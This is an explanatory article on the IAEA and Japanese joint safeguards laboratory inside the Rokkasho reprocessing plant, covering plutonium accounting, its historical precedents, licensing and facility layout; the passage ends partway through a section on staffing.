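# The On-Site Laboratory at Rokkasho: joint sample analysis by the IAEA and Japan inside a reprocessing plant

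## What the laboratory does and why inspectors need it

The On-Site Laboratory is a chemical laboratory for nuclear inspectors inside the Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant, in Aomori Prefecture at the northern end of Japan's main island. Analysts there measure the uranium and plutonium in small samples from the plant's tanks, and inspectors compare the results with the quantities the plant's owner has declared. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, shares the rooms and instruments with the Nuclear Material Control Center (NMCC), a foundation that inspects nuclear sites on behalf of the Japanese state. The laboratory occupies part of the plant's own analytical building and, according to the NMCC (2026), began work on 20 December 2004. The IAEA (2012) counts it as the third of its safeguards laboratories; the other two are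 at Seibersdorf, near Vienna.

### The plant and its inspectors

Spent fuel from a power reactor still contains most of its uranium and roughly one per cent plutonium, which formed while the fuel was in use. A reprocessing plant shears the fuel, dissolves it in acid and separates the uranium and plutonium from the waste so that fuel makers can use them again. The Japan Atomic Energy Commission's *White Paper on Nuclear Energy 2025* (2026) estimates that 1,000 kg of spent fuel can yield about 100 kg of mixed uranium and plutonium fuel and about 130 kg of reprocessed uranium fuel. The operator, Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited (JNFL), has not yet completed the Rokkasho plant; the commission gives the fiscal year ending in March 2027 as the target. At full capacity, the plant would take in 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, containing about 8 tonnes of plutonium, according to the Nuclear Regulation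 Authority's *Comprehensive Summary of Safeguards in Japan* (2019).

Reprocessing interests inspectors because a weapons programme would use much the same chemistry to separate plutonium. The plutonium in spent fuel is mixed with fission products so radioactive that nobody can handle it without heavy shielding, and reprocessing removes those products.

Safeguards are the checks that the IAEA and the state use to establish that declared nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Japan joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons in 1976, and the following year it concluded an agreement that puts all nuclear material on its territory under IAEA safeguards. The checks begin with the operator declaration, a statement of how much material the operator holds or has moved. JNFL, which operates the Rokkasho plant, measures its material, keeps the accounts and reports them, and inspectors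 then check whether the reports are true.

Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) has been responsible for the country's side of safeguards since April 2013, and it also owns the laboratory facility. It delegates much of the safeguards work to NMCC. Operators send accounting reports to the NRA, which passes them to NMCC. NMCC staff check the reports for errors and put the figures into the IAEA's format, and the NRA then sends them to the IAEA through the foreign ministry. In 2025, 2,177 holders of nuclear and other controlled material filed 4,958 reports (Nuclear Regulation Authority, 2026). NMCC also does most of the Japanese inspecting. In 2024 it spent 1,798 person-days on inspections, compared with 277 for the NRA's own inspectors (Nuclear Regulation Authority, 2025). NMCC had 174 staff in April 2026 and a budget of 4.1 billion yen for the year. The NRA describes the foundation as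 non-governmental, although most of its money comes from the government.

In Japan, IAEA inspectors usually work alongside NMCC's, at the same site and on the same day. In April 2026 the Nuclear Regulation Authority told operators that the country accounts for more than 20% of the IAEA's total inspection effort, measured in person-days. The IAEA cannot simply adopt NMCC's findings, because its task is to check the conduct of states and NMCC acts for Japan. At Rokkasho, therefore, staff of the two bodies may analyse a sample jointly or separately, but each body evaluates the data for itself.

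### Accounting for plutonium

The accounts work like those of a warehouse. Take what was in stock at the start of a period, add what came in, subtract what went out, and the result is what the books say should be there. Then measure what is actually there. The IAEA, in the 2022 edition of its Safeguards Glossary, calls the difference "material unaccounted for", or MUF, and writes it as

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

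where PB is the stock at the beginning, X the sum of all increases, Y the sum of all decreases and PE the stock at the end. Suppose that a plant starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 500 kg and ships 480 kg. The books then show 120 kg. If the operator measures 118 kg in the tanks and stores, 2 kg is unaccounted for.

Those 2 kg are not necessarily missing. In a store of sealed, countable items, the difference should be zero, and any other figure points to a mistake or worse. But a reprocessing plant handles liquids and powders, and every measurement of them carries some error, so the IAEA expects a difference other than zero. Its significance depends on how large it is relative to the combined uncertainty of all the measurements behind it. A difference of 2 kg is unremarkable if the standard uncertainty is 3 kg, but if the standard uncertainty is 0.5 kg, the difference is four times as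 large and has to be explained.

The operator calculates the amount of plutonium in a tank by multiplying the volume of the solution by its plutonium concentration. The in-tank instruments at Rokkasho measure volume and density in real time, but not the concentrations of the elements (Johnson and Ehinger, *Designing and Operating for Safeguards*, 2010). To find those, somebody has to draw a sample and analyse it.

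How good must the analysis be? The IAEA's yardstick is the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material from which one cannot exclude the manufacture of a nuclear explosive. For plutonium it is 8 kg, a figure that allows for losses in manufacture and is not a critical mass. An advisory group proposed the IAEA's numerical goals in 1977, and the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* stresses that the group offered them as provisional guidelines for planning, not as requirements. They have lasted all the same. Set against Rokkasho's design capacity, the yardstick is severe:

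8,000 kg a year × 0.1% = 8 kg

An error of 0.1% in measuring a year's plutonium is as large as one significant quantity, 8 kg. Random errors partly cancel over many batches, but a consistent bias accumulates, so a badly calibrated instrument that read 0.1% high or low all year would produce a discrepancy of the full 8 kg.

Actual plants do much worse than 0.1%. Based on operating experience from the 1970s, the IAEA expects a reprocessing plant to close its plutonium balance with a relative standard deviation of 1%. Over a year at Rokkasho's full capacity that comes to 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, so the loss of one significant quantity would be a tenth of a standard deviation. Even if measurements were ten times better, the loss would equal only one standard deviation, and chance alone produces an apparent loss at least that large about one time in six. Ehinger and Johnson (2009),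 in *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards*, write that everyone had always recognised that the available measurements could not statistically detect the diversion of one significant quantity from a plant of this scale. The IAEA therefore added about 70 surveillance cameras and more than 50 measuring or monitoring systems, including radiation detectors and continuous monitoring of the flow of solutions.

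A precise laboratory is still useful because a diverter can hide a theft in more than one way. One is to take so little at a time that the loss falls within ordinary measurement error. Another is to falsify the records. Suppose a tank holds 100 kg of plutonium in solution, and someone draws off 8% of the liquid and replaces it with acid. The level is unchanged, the operator still declares 100 kg, and the books balance. An independent analysis of one sample would find a concentration 8% below the declared one, a difference far larger than a competent laboratory's error. If someone instead took the same 8 kg from a whole year's production, at 0.1% of each batch, the analysts would probably miss it. Sampling can therefore catch large false declarations about particular tanks, but other monitoring has to make up for its weakness against small ones spread across many batches.

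### Why the answer must come quickly

The IAEA estimates how long a state would need to turn diverted material into the metal parts of a bomb, assuming it has already built and tested everything else it needs for the conversion. The estimate is one to three months for plutonium still inside irradiated fuel, and one to three weeks for plutonium nitrate, plutonium oxide and mixtures of uranium and plutonium oxides, with the pure compounds towards the lower end. Reprocessing therefore shortens the time needed from months to weeks. The Rokkasho process ends with plutonium mixed with uranium, which the Nuclear Regulation Authority attributes to concern about proliferation, but by the IAEA's estimates the mixing adds a couple of weeks at most.

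Inspectors therefore look for two kinds of diversion. In a protracted diversion, small amounts add up to a significant quantity over the whole accounting period, and the balance at the end of the period is one way to detect it. An abrupt diversion removes a significant quantity in a single action, and waiting until the end of the year to detect it would be far too late. Eight tonnes of plutonium a year averages about 22 kg a day, or one significant quantity roughly every nine hours.

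For this reason, the inspectors verify the stock in the process while the plant is running. They originally planned to check it monthly, but the plant's sampling system could not draw from enough tanks at once to give them a statistically adequate set of samples. According to Ehinger and Johnson, they therefore switched to smaller checks about every ten days. These checks lose much of their value if the results of one have not arrived from a laboratory on another continent before the next is due.

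### Watch, ship or analyse on site

An inspector who wants to know the concentration in a tank has, broadly, three options. The cheapest is to stand beside the operator's analyst and write down what the instrument shows, which is largely what inspectors did at the first reprocessing plant the IAEA visited, in 1969. This gives an immediate result, but any error or deceit in the operator's sample, calibration or software carries over into the inspector's record. Inspectors can reduce that dependence by auditing the operator's methods and quality controls. *Technical Review of Operator's Destructive Analyses at the Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant* (2014) discusses this approach for a laboratory that analyses thousands of samples. An audit makes the operator's figures more believable, but it does not give the inspector a second measurement to compare them with.

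Shipping the sample to Seibersdorf gives the clearest separation from the host, meaning the state or company under inspection. The IAEA owns the building and employs the staff. Samples arrive in anonymous bar-coded containers, and the scientists who analyse them do not know which country they came from. But highly radioactive solutions have to be treated and dried before they can travel, so Seibersdorf receives a small dried residue, while an on-site laboratory can work with a larger quantity of the liquid itself. The operator also has to prepare the shipments and do the paperwork, and the IAEA has to pay for transport.

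The number of samples makes it harder to send them elsewhere for analysis. In 2012 the IAEA's laboratories at Seibersdorf were receiving about 600 samples of nuclear material a year from all over the world, while the IAEA expected the On-Site Laboratory to handle 350 a year from one plant at full operation. *Back-up plan for On-Site Laboratory at Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant* (Kikuchi, Sato and Tokai, 2023), written by JNFL staff, calls shipment to other laboratories "not practical" while the plant is running, given the number of samples and the preparation each needs. JNFL benefits from on-site analysis because it spares the company work, but the IAEA's own figures support the same conclusion.

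Before construction, an international group of experts recommended analysing samples inside the plant to save shipping costs and get results in time. According to Johnson and Ehinger, the finished laboratory produces results equal in quality to Seibersdorf's, allows tighter control over the inspectors' samples and leaves less opportunity for tampering. Leftover material can go back into the plant's process instead of becoming waste in Austria. Euratom, the European safeguards agency, also opened its own laboratory at Sellafield in England, which provided results within 48 hours, according to *Euratom opens UK laboratory* in Nuclear Engineering International.

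One drawback is the cost of building and running a second laboratory inside a radioactive plant. A less obvious one is that the inspectors must receive their samples through the operator's pipes and share their instruments with the state's analysts. Johnson and Ehinger recommend that the IAEA, the state and the operator decide case by case whether to use this arrangement at large plants in the future.

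NMCC has experience with both kinds of laboratory because it also runs one at Tokai, in Ibaraki Prefecture, for the rest of the country. Its June 2026 brochure compares the two.

| | Tokai | Rokkasho |
|---|---|---|
| Facilities served | All in Japan except JNFL's reprocessing plant | JNFL's reprocessing plant only |
| Location | Separate analytical building | Inside the reprocessing plant |
| Who does the work | NMCC | NMCC and the IAEA, on shared equipment |
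| How samples arrive | By road, some after treatment at the facility they come from | By pneumatic tube |
| Where analysts handle them | Glove boxes | Shielded analytical cells and glove boxes |
| Main instruments | Mass spectrometer, titration apparatus | Mass spectrometer, hybrid K-edge densitometer (an X-ray instrument), density meter, absorption spectrophotometer |

The pneumatic tube and the X-ray instrument save time, and the shielded cells allow analysts to work on solutions that would be hazardous to transport by road. Rokkasho also differs in who does the work. At other Japanese plants that handle material in bulk, Japanese and IAEA inspectors take samples in parallel. The Japanese samples go to Tokai and the IAEA's normally go to Seibersdorf, so the distance between the laboratories is enough to keep the results separate. At Rokkasho both inspectorates work in the same rooms and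 have to keep their results separate by other means.

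## 1969 to 1992: why inspectors wanted a laboratory inside the plant

The IAEA first inspected a reprocessing plant in 1969, at West Valley in New York State, but its inspectors had no laboratory inside one for another 35 years. During that time they relied on the operator's instruments, a research institute that happened to be nearby, and samples small enough to send to Austria for analysis.

### West Valley: copying the operator's readings

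Nuclear Fuel Services, a private company, ran the West Valley plant, which reprocessed fuel for electricity companies and the US government. The United States voluntarily let the IAEA in to help the agency work out how to inspect such a plant. The IAEA followed fuel from two reactors through manufacture, irradiation and reprocessing. According to Ehinger and Johnson, its inspectors lived near the plant during the two separate runs that processed this fuel and were on call for the important measurements.

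The company operating the plant made those measurements. It found the volume in a tank with water manometers, which show pressure as the height of a column of water. It analysed the incoming fuel solution with a mass spectrometer, and later in the process it counted alpha particles. Some plutonium isotopes emit far more alpha particles than others, so a count can be converted to a mass of plutonium only if the mixture of isotopes is known. The company took that mixture from its analysis of the incoming fuel, so an error there could carry over into later figures. Inspectors who copied down all the readings had no independent way to check them.

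The plant's customers went further and checked the company's measurements themselves. After each run, the company had to give the customer a report on how much material it had recovered and lost, which they used to settle their accounts. The customer, an electricity company, usually sent an agent to watch the measurements and review the figures. Over the years, these agents began to dilute samples and send them to independent laboratories. Ehinger and Johnson trace the IAEA's later use of Seibersdorf, and eventually the On-Site Laboratory, back to this practice. The customers' motive was commercial and unrelated to weapons, since they were paying by results and did not want to leave the measurements entirely to the seller.

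The IAEA learned that it needed to make more measurements of its own, but it had neither the technology nor a say in how companies built their plants. At the time, states did not have to notify the IAEA of a new plant until six months before it opened, so inspectors had to fit any equipment into a finished building. West Valley worked in short runs and inspectors could take inventory between them, but this would be harder at later plants. The Barnwell plant, which the United States had built by the late 1970s but never used for commercial reprocessing, could handle five tonnes of fuel a day for 200 to 250 days a year.

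### Karlsruhe: an institute next door

The IAEA dealt with continuous operation on a small scale at a reprocessing plant in Karlsruhe, West Germany, which ran from 1971 to 1990. The plant could process about 30 tonnes of fuel a year and produce around 300 kg of plutonium, or nearly 40 significant quantities. Inspectors were on duty or on call day and night and needed quick results for the dissolved fuel coming in and the plutonium solution going out.

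Fortunately, a European Commission research institute near the plant specialised in plutonium and other heavy elements. The institute, now part of the Commission's Joint Research Centre, analysed the plant's samples, and IAEA inspectors took part. To get results sooner, the institute developed the hybrid K-edge densitometer, the X-ray instrument that analysts now use at Rokkasho.

Even an accurate independent laboratory will miss plutonium that the operator has filtered out of a sample before handing it over. Shearing and dissolving spent fuel leaves a residue of fine particles, some of them undissolved fuel that may contain plutonium. The IAEA learned that the operator was filtering samples before analysis, which removed these particles and left their plutonium out of the results. The filtering need not have been intended to deceive. The IAEA suspected that the particles accounted for part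 of the difference between the plutonium that reactor owners had declared in their fuel and the amount that the plant measured on arrival. The quantities were very small, and Ehinger and Johnson report that experts still dispute them.

The inspectors also copied out the traces from the plant's pen recorders for 25 tanks and used them to settle discrepancies. The IAEA had no proof that the traces were genuine, but an operator who wanted to fake a transfer would have had to falsify several charts consistently. The plant was also small enough for inspectors to learn their way around and notice anything unusual. None of this would carry over easily to a large plant with digital controls and no plutonium institute nearby.

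### Tokai: samples small enough to ship

Japan's first reprocessing plant, at Tokai, began operating in 1978 with a capacity of around 100 tonnes a year. The IAEA kept one inspector there on each of three shifts and sent more for the monthly stock check. The IAEA's laboratory was about 9,000 km away, and a flask of dissolved spent fuel is too radioactive to send as ordinary air freight.

The United States organised a programme of experiments at Tokai to help the IAEA, and one idea from it was to ship resin beads instead of liquid. When a technician leaves a few beads of ion-exchange resin in a sample of fuel dissolved in strong nitric acid, the beads collect uranium and plutonium while most of the fission products stay in the liquid. The beads carry very little material or radioactivity, but a mass spectrometer can still measure the isotopes on them.

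A bead takes up only a small part of the plutonium in the sample, so measuring the amount on the bead does not give the concentration in the tank. Someone at the plant must add a known quantity of one isotope to a measured quantity of the sample before the beads go in. The laboratory abroad then calculates the concentration from the change in the isotope ratio. The accuracy of its result is limited by how well the sample was weighed, diluted and mixed at the plant.

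Inspectors also had to know where the liquid had come from. At a reprocessing plant, remote equipment draws samples from tanks behind thick shielding, so an inspector sees the vial arrive but not the tank. An analyst in Austria could measure that vial perfectly and still know nothing about the tank if someone had switched the liquid or drawn it from somewhere else. Ehinger and Johnson list what the IAEA learned from this. Inspectors must be able to verify the source of a remotely drawn sample. Whenever a sample is out of their hands, they need a person watching it, cameras and seals, or a vial that would reveal tampering. The plant must also give them their own laboratory space for preparing and storing samples. Inspectors therefore already needed a room at the plant, even when the final analysis was done in Austria.

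Inspectors at Tokai would have liked a sampling system they could trust unattended, but adding one to the existing plant would have been too intrusive and expensive. In 1987 the IAEA began an improvement plan that listed 28 needs and took about ten years. The plan showed how little the IAEA understood of the plant's operations and how little influence it had had on the early design. Johnson and Ehinger's later paper and the 2009 report both give as the main lesson from Tokai that the operator and inspectors should start talking early enough to design safeguards along with the rest of the plant.

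### What shipping costs

The delay matters most when a result disagrees with the operator's declaration. Inspectors will want to measure again, but at a plant that runs continuously, the solution will have left the tank long before, so they can only retest what remains of the original sample. A laboratory on site lets them repeat a doubtful measurement while the solution is still available.

Drying a sample for transport also rules out some of the quickest methods, such as X-ray densitometry, which measures concentration in a liquid. The laboratory must instead calculate the original concentration from weights and dilutions recorded at the plant, so the result depends more on how the operator prepared the sample.

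Europe offers some evidence of how paperwork can hinder shipments of radioactive material. The European Commission planned to supply its own laboratories at reprocessing plants with reference solutions, which analysts use for calibration, from its institutes in Belgium and Germany. According to ESARDA (2018), the European association for safeguards research, organising and delivering the material took so long, and plutonium solutions proved so unstable, that the analysts gave up the plan. They tried preparing solutions on site and finally settled on dried reference material from Belgium. These shipments were small, well-characterised quantities moving between sites of a single organisation and its hosts. Shipping spent fuel samples from Japan to Austria is unlikely to go more smoothly.

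Much of this burden grows with the number of samples, whereas the cost of a laboratory is mostly fixed. Shipping samples was awkward but workable at a plant like Tokai. Rokkasho would have eight times Tokai's capacity, which strengthened the case for an on-site laboratory.

### The LASCAR forum

Some governments and safeguards experts doubted that the IAEA could safeguard a plant of Rokkasho's size. In 1987 Japan offered the IAEA extra money to study the problem, which led to a forum on large-scale reprocessing known as LASCAR. The forum formally opened in October 1988, according to Marsh in *Safeguards In The Chemical Separation Area of a Reprocessing Plant*. More than 50 experts took part from the IAEA, the European Commission, and governments, laboratories and companies in France, West Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. They held 19 sessions and delivered their report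 in Japan in May 1992, as Kurihara recounts in *The Conclusions of the LASCAR Forum*. Their main conclusion was that inspectors had a wide range of techniques for effectively safeguarding the large commercial plants of the 1990s.

This group recommended an inspectors' laboratory at the plant itself. Ehinger and Johnson give two practical reasons, lower shipping costs and timely results. They do not mention independence, which would have been an odd argument for moving the work, since Seibersdorf was already independent of the operator and a laboratory inside the operator's building could only be less so.

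The forum did address independence for instruments in the rest of the plant. It preferred inspectors to have their own equipment, but accepted that shortages of money and space would sometimes force them to use the operator's. They would then need authentication, meaning measures to show that a reading is genuine.

Japan paid for much of the forum's work, and all five countries operated large reprocessing plants or intended to, so the participants had an interest in concluding that effective safeguards were possible. Ehinger and Johnson add that some of the recommended measures proved more expensive and technically demanding than the members had expected. The advice on a laboratory is easier to trust than the general conclusion, because the Commission soon tried it out at two plants.

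### Sellafield and La Hague

The Euratom Treaty requires the Commission to safeguard all civil nuclear material in the European Union, including material in member states that have nuclear weapons. Its inspectors therefore faced the same problem at Sellafield in England and La Hague in France. Most samples from Sellafield went to Karlsruhe for analysis, according to CORDIS's *Breakthrough for nuclear safeguards as on-site laboratory is inaugurated in Sellafield*, and a large new reprocessing plant at Sellafield was going to produce many more. The Commission's safeguards staff had accepted the idea of on-site analysis by the late 1980s. A review in the early 1990s concluded that they should avoid transporting samples to a central laboratory because of the cost and delay, according to *The Euratom Safeguards On-Site Laboratories at the Reprocessing Plants of La Hague* (Casteleyn, Duinslaeger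 and colleagues, 2010). This conclusion agrees with LASCAR's, but the two are not independent, because the Commission had taken part in that forum.

The Sellafield laboratory opened in October 1999 and the one at La Hague on 6 June 2000, each after about ten years of planning and construction. The Sellafield laboratory cost £5.1 million, though Nuclear Engineering International reported that it would reduce total costs. The Commission's energy department owned both laboratories, and analysts from the institute at Karlsruhe ran them. According to ESARDA, a team of two to four analysts worked each week, for about 45 weeks a year, with at least two because safety rules forbade working alone.

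The designers allowed for up to 1,000 samples a year at Sellafield and, according to Areva's *Inauguration of the Analytical On-Site Laboratory at La Hague* (2000), more than 1,500 at La Hague. The actual number was much lower. Ten years after the opening, CORDIS's *JRC's on-site nuclear safety labs mark 10th anniversary* reported that the institute's analysts handled around 800 samples a year from plants that together reprocessed about 2,000 tonnes of fuel, or 0.4 samples per tonne. The IAEA's estimate for Rokkasho at full operation was 350 samples from 800 tonnes, or 0.44 per tonne, which looks realistic by European standards. By 2018 the two European laboratories had received almost 15,000 samples between them. The Joint Research Centre has since counted around 15,000 at La Hague alone, over more than two decades, which suggests that La Hague had the larger share.

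The Commission owned the laboratories, but they came under the operator's site licence, and the analysts had to train under the site's rules and follow them like the operator's own staff. At Sellafield the most radioactive samples, which were of dissolved fuel, never reached the inspectors' laboratory at full strength. The reference isotope was added in the plant's own shielded cells, and the laboratory received only a diluted portion. Any new equipment needed the operator's permission. Before the analysts could replace the floor of a glove box, they had to film tests of the cutting tool to satisfy the operator that it was safe, and then find a grade of fire-resistant plastic that was difficult to buy in Europe in small quantities. In 2018 a set of new radiation detectors had passed its tests at Karlsruhe and was waiting for the operator's paperwork.

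The Commission eventually lost ownership of its laboratory equipment at Sellafield as well. Under the *Agreement on the withdrawal of the United Kingdom* (2020), Euratom's safeguards equipment in Britain became British property at the end of that year, in return for its book value. An annex to the March 2019 text of the agreement lists the laboratory's mass spectrometer, X-ray and gamma-ray instruments and glove boxes among the items to hand over. *Improvement of Laboratory Capabilities* (Buda, Casteleyn and colleagues, 2023) names only Karlsruhe and La Hague as places where the Joint Research Centre analyses nuclear material for the Commission.

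The centre's account of La Hague, with figures up to 2020, describes weekly visits by two or three analysts and a programme of instrument upgrades. The Covid-19 pandemic closed the laboratory for only a few extra weeks. The analysts' home laboratory at Karlsruhe is accredited under the international standard for testing laboratories. It also regularly compares its results with those of other laboratories, according to *The Joint Research Centre’s Expertise in Nuclear Safeguards Sample Analysis* (2025).

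When Sellafield's laboratory opened, the IAEA already had plans for a similar one in Japan, which the Joint Research Centre helped to set up. Rokkasho could adopt the Karlsruhe X-ray instrument and draw on the experience of running a small laboratory inside another operator's plant. Its ownership had to be different, however. In Europe a single body owned the laboratory, employed the analysts and judged the results, whereas at Rokkasho the IAEA would have to share the laboratory with inspectors from the state it was checking.

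## Building, licensing and staffing the laboratory

The IAEA has its own building at Seibersdorf, but at Rokkasho it works in an analytical building owned by JNFL. The NRA owns the laboratory inside, and NMCC runs the laboratory and holds the licence to handle nuclear material there. IAEA analysts work there under an arrangement with NMCC. The laboratory relies on JNFL's ventilation, drains and other utilities.

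### From construction to the first samples

Japan's science ministry, which then oversaw the country's safeguards, installed the laboratory in part of the plant, according to the Nuclear Material Control Center's (NMCC) recruitment guide for 2020. Preparations had begun by April 2001, when Japan started a programme of technical support to the IAEA for the joint laboratory. NMCC still listed the programme as open in 2026. Builders finished a separate office building in Rokkasho in October 2002, and NMCC set up its regional centre there on 1 April 2003.

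The laboratory takes up one corner of JNFL's analytical building. A separate building would have needed its own shielding, filtered ventilation and radioactive waste disposal. JNFL had to provide these for its own analysts anyway, so sharing them presumably saved a good deal of money. Sharing the building also kept the inspectors close to the samples.

The last stage before opening was to test the instruments. *The safeguards analysis applied to the RRP*, a paper that NMCC and ministry staff gave at a conference in Rokkasho on 11 November 2004, describes the work. The main instruments were in place, and NMCC was still adjusting them. It measured test samples and held functional and acceptance tests with IAEA staff. A functional test generally checks that an instrument works as designed, and an acceptance test checks that it meets its users' requirements. NMCC was aiming for the International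 Target Values of 2000, a list of the measurement uncertainties that a good safeguards laboratory should be able to achieve.

The IAEA had good reason to attend the tests, because it would later have to base its conclusions about Japan on these instruments. If NMCC had handed them over already adjusted, the IAEA would have had to take NMCC's word for how they performed. Attending gave the IAEA its own baseline, though a test in 2004 could not rule out later changes to an instrument or its software.

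The laboratory opened on 20 December 2004, less than six weeks after the conference. The Nuclear Regulation Authority dates joint operation by the IAEA and Japan from 2005. The difference probably depends on what counts as operation. According to the recruitment guide, analysts began measuring uranium in 2005, during the plant's tests with uranium. They began measuring plutonium in 2006, more than a year after the laboratory opened, when the tests moved on to spent fuel.

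The NRA later took over the laboratory from the science ministry, along with responsibility for safeguards. The Japanese state owns the laboratory where the IAEA does much of its checking on Japan, and also pays for NMCC's work there. It hired the foundation under contract until 1999, when it designated NMCC as its inspection body and switched to an annual grant.

### Three analysis rooms on two floors

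According to documents NMCC filed with the Nuclear Regulation Authority in 2022, the three analysis rooms are on the ground floor and in the second basement, and most of the support rooms are on the floor between them.

| Floor | Room | Equipment or use |
|---|---|---|
| Ground floor | Analysis room 2 | Five glove boxes for low-activity material |
| Ground floor | Analysis room 3 | Six glove boxes for mass spectrometry |
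| Ground floor | Instrument room | Storage and repair of instruments |
| First basement | Health physics room | Radiation monitoring and alarms |
| First basement | Work room, changing room and electrical room | Support, including the electrical panels for the pneumatic tube |
| Second basement | Analysis room 1 | Five shielded cells and five glove boxes for medium-activity material |
| Second basement | Storage room | Sorting and packing of solid waste |

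Analysts need both cells and glove boxes because the samples pose two kinds of danger. Samples that still contain fission products have to stay behind shielding, where analysts move them with mechanical arms. Purified plutonium is very harmful if inhaled but gives off much less penetrating radiation, so a sealed box with gloves fixed into its wall is usually enough. The most radioactive work therefore takes place in the second basement, and samples with little radioactivity can go to the ground floor.

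The radiation monitors follow the same division. Each of the three analysis rooms has a monitor for dust that emits alpha particles, as plutonium does. Only analysis room 1 also has one for dust that emits beta particles, as fission products typically do.

Fans keep the air pressure inside the cells and glove boxes 250 to 400 pascals below that of the room, so that any leak draws air in instead of letting plutonium out. An alarm sounds if the difference shrinks to 50 pascals. More suction would pull the gloves into the box so hard that the analysts could not use them properly, making the work no safer. Most cells and several glove boxes also have an alarm that sounds at 60°C.

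A locked store keeps nuclear material on two steel shelves fixed to the floor. It can hold dried samples, oxide powder, solutions and metal. Staff put each item in a bottle or ampoule, seal it in a plastic bag and place the bag in a metal container with a lid. NMCC removed the figures for maximum quantities from the published documents.

Although the laboratory is in JNFL's building, it is a separate radiation-controlled area with its own walls, signs and entrance. NMCC's head of safety management controls who goes in. JNFL owns the perimeter fence, and NMCC may leave inspecting it to JNFL, according to the 2020 version of the safety rules filed with the Nuclear Regulation Authority.

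### Air, drains and waste

Air from the laboratory's cells and glove boxes passes through high-efficiency filters and then joins the building's shared ventilation system, which sends it to the plant's main stack. NMCC measures the radioactive dust in the air before it leaves. The formal boundary between the inspectors' laboratory and the reprocessing plant is the first joint on the laboratory's side of the exhaust duct.

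Liquid waste also goes to JNFL. NMCC's licence application puts the volume at about 26 cubic metres a year of very low-level liquid and about 130 cubic metres a year of liquid that the plant classes as inactive, or about 430 litres a day in total. Staff collect the waste in containers, measure its radioactivity and dilute it if it exceeds the legal limit for water outside the site. They must keep any waste that is still above the limit after dilution. They release the rest into the drains, and JNFL treats it and discharges it into the sea.

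The laboratory also produces about nine cubic metres of solid waste a year. The waste storage room covers only about seven square metres and may hold no more than two cubic metres, so NMCC has to keep handing waste over. It gives JNFL a copy of the record of each drum's contents.

These services give JNFL considerable influence over whether the laboratory can work. If the pressure in a cell or glove box leaves the normal range, the analysts must stop handling nuclear material. They may continue while the shared ventilation is off for maintenance or because of a power cut, but only if NMCC has already approved a plan to stop contamination from spreading. JNFL could therefore halt most analysis, by accident or on purpose, by switching off the fans. The inspectors would notice at once, so this is a less serious weakness than a falsified sample. It could still delay them by days, though, and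 the laboratory is meant to provide quick results.

### Japanese law and the IAEA's analysts

Japanese law requires a licence to use nuclear material, and NMCC holds the laboratory's licence. According to the application to the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), the licence covers part of the analytical building at JNFL's reprocessing site. NMCC also writes the laboratory's safety rules, which the NRA must approve.

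Article 3 of those rules requires the director of NMCC's Rokkasho centre, by arrangement with the IAEA, to make IAEA staff obey the relevant laws and the safety rules. The wording is probably indirect because the IAEA is an international organisation. NMCC cannot give orders to the IAEA's employees as it can to its own, so the IAEA has to agree that they will comply, and the director answers to the NRA if they do not. The July 2018 version mentioned only the safety rules, and NMCC added the laws in its 2020 revision, which it described as a clarification.

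The same article groups NMCC and IAEA personnel together as "staff and others". It puts JNFL's employees and contractors, who come in to look after shared equipment, in a separate category with outside companies. They must also follow the rules, again by arrangement between the director and their employer.

IAEA analysts therefore take the same safety training as NMCC's. Anyone who will handle nuclear material needs at least seven and a half hours of training: 90 minutes on the law and the rules, 120 on the equipment, 120 on radiation protection, 60 on handling the material and 60 on emergencies. NMCC can excuse people from subjects they already know. Only people whom NMCC judges competent, and trainees under supervision, may operate the cells and glove boxes. The laboratory holds an emergency drill at least once a year.

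Article 41 covers transfers of material between the plant and the laboratory. The head of NMCC's analysis section draws up a transfer plan, the head of the analysis department checks it, a qualified nuclear fuel supervisor must consent to it, and the director approves it. When the material arrives, the section head must check that the equipment is sound and that the amount does not exceed the laboratory's limit. Before a reorganisation in 2022, the department head could give the final approval, according to a comparison filed with the Nuclear Regulation Authority.

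All these people belong to NMCC's safety organisation, and the article does not require a signature from the IAEA or JNFL. The IAEA therefore cannot bring a sample into the laboratory without NMCC's approval. The rule is a safety measure, since too much plutonium in one place could start a chain reaction. It does not prevent a single plan from covering a series of samples. Sending material off the site requires another plan and the director's approval, so an IAEA sample sent to Seibersdorf also needs NMCC's consent.

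The IAEA also needs Japan's consent for the inspectors it sends. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Inspector (Radioanalyst)(P3)*, an advertisement for an analyst's job at the laboratory, its Board of Governors must approve every inspector and the country concerned must accept the appointment. This is the normal procedure for all IAEA inspectors. Whether these rules limit the IAEA's independence depends mainly on who controls the samples and the data.

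### Permission for a pipe

NMCC wanted to fit 11 glove boxes with pipes to which staff could connect a carbon dioxide fire extinguisher, a small change that shows how the licensing works. The shielded cells and the medium-activity glove boxes already had such pipes, but these other 11 glove boxes had only plugged openings.

NMCC applied to the Nuclear Regulation Authority for permission on 9 September 2022 and sent in corrections on 13 January 2023. In a supporting document, it calculated that the longest pipe would be 2.47 metres long and hold 0.124 litres, about a ten-thousandth of the volume of a glove box, which was too little to disturb the air pressure inside. It also had to explain how the pipe would withstand an earthquake and how a valve would keep contaminated air from escaping. The authority gave permission on 6 February 2023.

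According to the Nuclear Regulation Authority's review, its officials also had to confirm that the change would not lead to nuclear material being used for non-peaceful purposes. The law sets this condition for every such licence, including one for a laboratory meant to detect such use.

Sellafield's analysts had similar trouble with the floor of a glove box, but they had to satisfy the operator. At Rokkasho the decision was up to the NRA, which owns and licenses the laboratory, oversees NMCC and provides most of its funding. The NRA therefore has an obvious conflict of interest when it judges the laboratory's safety. The delay over the pipe suggests that it does not approve applications without scrutiny, though a single minor case is weak evidence.

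The corrections of January 2023 also shortened the period for which NMCC planned to use nuclear material. The original period ran until the end of decommissioning, while the corrected one ran to the end of the fiscal year three years ahead. The licence therefore lasts a few years at a time, and NMCC presumably has to apply again whenever the period runs out, although the IAEA needs the laboratory for as long as the plant operates.

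### Staff and money

NMCC's 2022 licence application lists 45 technicians with experience of handling nuclear material.

| Experience | Technicians |
|---|---|
| Under 5 years | 3 |
| 5 to under 10 years | 7 |
| 10 to under 20 years | 17 |
| 20 years or more | 18 |

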